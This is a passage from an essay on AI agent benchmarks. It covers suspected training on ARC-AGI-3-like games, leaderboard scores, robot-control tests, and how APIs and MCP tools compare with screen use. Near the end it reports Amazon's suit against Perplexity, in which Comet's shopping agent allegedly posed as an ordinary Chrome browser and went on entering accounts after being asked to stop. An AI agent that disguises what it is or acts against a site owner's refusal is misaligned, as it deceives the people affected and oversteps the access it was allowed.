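Scores could also have risen because companies trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize believes something like this happened to its two earlier tests, which are static puzzles on coloured grids. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, then repeat this millions of times. During one verification, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in the puzzles, even though the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or say which colour each number stood for.

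To make this harder, ARC-AGI-3 keeps most of its games private, and these differ from the public ones by design, so training on the public games alone would be of limited help. But the format is public, and a company that can commission copies of websites can also commission puzzle games in that format.

The best evidence of such training concerns Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became known. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private test of interactive puzzle games. That was about the same as two models that it beat, or might be expected to beat, on other tests. It also improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined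 rules in a less familiar way.

Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be a fluke, and that a puzzle with common mechanics doesn't test novelty. The older model had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it did much worse overall. Ning later said that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by a smaller amount. Opus 5 probably gained both some general ability and some familiarity with this sort of game, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of each.

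Training on similar games can't explain the gap between Astra's two scores, because the model was the same in both. It could explain part of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%. A method from *DiG-bench* (2026), a test of discovery in games, could help investigate this. It compares a model's progress when it is given the rules with its progress when it has to discover them. If a model has practised the genre, withholding the rules should reduce its progress only a little when the mechanics are common, and much more when they are strange. *DiG-bench* also rewrote the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, to see how hard they would be if the model didn't have to interpret a picture.

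Several companies have reached the top since September. In late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed these scores:

| Model | Date of entry (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | 98.5% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | 98.5% | 97.46% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 2.55% |
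| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 7 | 89.0% | 2.82% |

The list doesn't show which harness was used. GPT-6's listed score of 99.95% can only be the adapter result, so the other high scores may also come from adapters and shouldn't be compared with Opus 5's 30.16%. The smaller models do well on the static puzzles but almost completely fail at the games, so they did not learn to explore from whatever practice made them good at ARC-AGI-1.

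The winners' skill also has limits. In November, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had nine leading models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before it faced changed rooms and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, completing 61 of its 100 attempts. It played a toy piano without trouble. None of the models got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put five dishes in the rack between them. Grasping was a persistent problem, so these failures may come more from poor finger control than from not learning what the task required.

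### Buttons for people and commands for programs

Every player in ARC-AGI-3 has the same few keys, but in office work people can also rebuild the controls. An agent that uses a computer as a person does receives pictures of the screen and replies with clicks and keystrokes. This works with almost any program because programs are designed for people, just as a humanoid robot suits a workstation designed for people, with racks and hand tools. The alternative is an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program can use to work with another. With an API, the agent can request all unpaid invoices from March and get a list, instead of opening a menu, setting two filters and scrolling.

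The classic experiment is *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 real bugs to fix in Python projects. With an ordinary Linux command line, the model fixed 11%. With commands designed for a language model, the same model fixed 18%. The new interface showed 100 lines of a file at a time, kept search results short and rejected any edit that broke the program's syntax. Removing the syntax check lowered the result to 15%, and showing whole files lowered it to 12.7%. A search tool that stepped through matches one by one, as many editors for people do, lowered it to 12%, which was worse than having no special search command.

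Newer models depend less on such help. In 2025 the same research group released mini-SWE-agent, a version of about 100 lines that gives the model only a command line. With Claude Sonnet 4, it fixed about 65% of a different selection of bugs. The two selections differ too much to compare the results directly, but having only a command line was clearly no longer a serious obstacle. This fits Floridi's concession, which implies that a more capable machine needs less enveloping.

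*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared browsing websites with calling their APIs on the same tasks in WebArena, a set of working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. An agent that browsed the pages completed 14.8% of the tasks, one that called the APIs completed 29.2%, and one that could do either completed 38.9%. A single API call can replace a long string of clicks, any of which may go wrong. But an API covers only what its developers included, so the agent still needs the page for everything else.

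An API also takes work to connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for describing a program's commands to any model. Someone has to write the description once per program, and then every compatible agent can use it. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tested agents on desktop tasks with the screen alone and with MCP tools added. The tools raised OpenAI's o3 from 8.3% to 20.4% with a limit of 15 steps, but Claude Sonnet 4 only from 40.1% to 43.3% with a limit of 50. Even the best models used the tools in only about a third of the cases, so they missed part of the potential gain. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 are old now, and a stronger model might gain less because it handles the screen better, or more because it chooses tools better.

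The interface can matter just as much for a recent model, at least when the controls are slow. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts, and the median attempt took 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools that let the model set the speed of a movement and send several commands at once. With these tools, Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, the median time fell to four minutes, and the average computing cost fell from $164 to $13. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the savings in time and money are large.

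Robocurve developed those tools with Codex, which runs on OpenAI's models. When a model writes its own controls, it learns the job partly by making the tool, as with the coding agents that build training setups for robots. Astra also made its own tools in the games when ARC Prize tested it in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which lets a model run code. For tu93, it wrote separate programs to find routes through the maze, handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against the game. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize credits the result to the model and its tools together.

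### When the owner refuses

An agent that can use the same screens people use doesn't need an API, but it may still need permission. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser whose built-in agent could shop for customers. Amazon complained that the agent entered customers' accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Perplexity had ignored requests to stop. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a user should have the same rights as the user, and accused Amazon of protecting the advertising it shows to human shoppers.

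The dispute has little to do with how well the agent shops, because if Amazon can lawfully keep agents out, even one that shops as well as a person is of no use there. A shop that wants agents' business can publish a good set of commands that lets a much weaker model place an order. Site owners can therefore change which tasks agents complete without any change in the agents, so a count of automated purchases would be a poor measure of the agents' skill.
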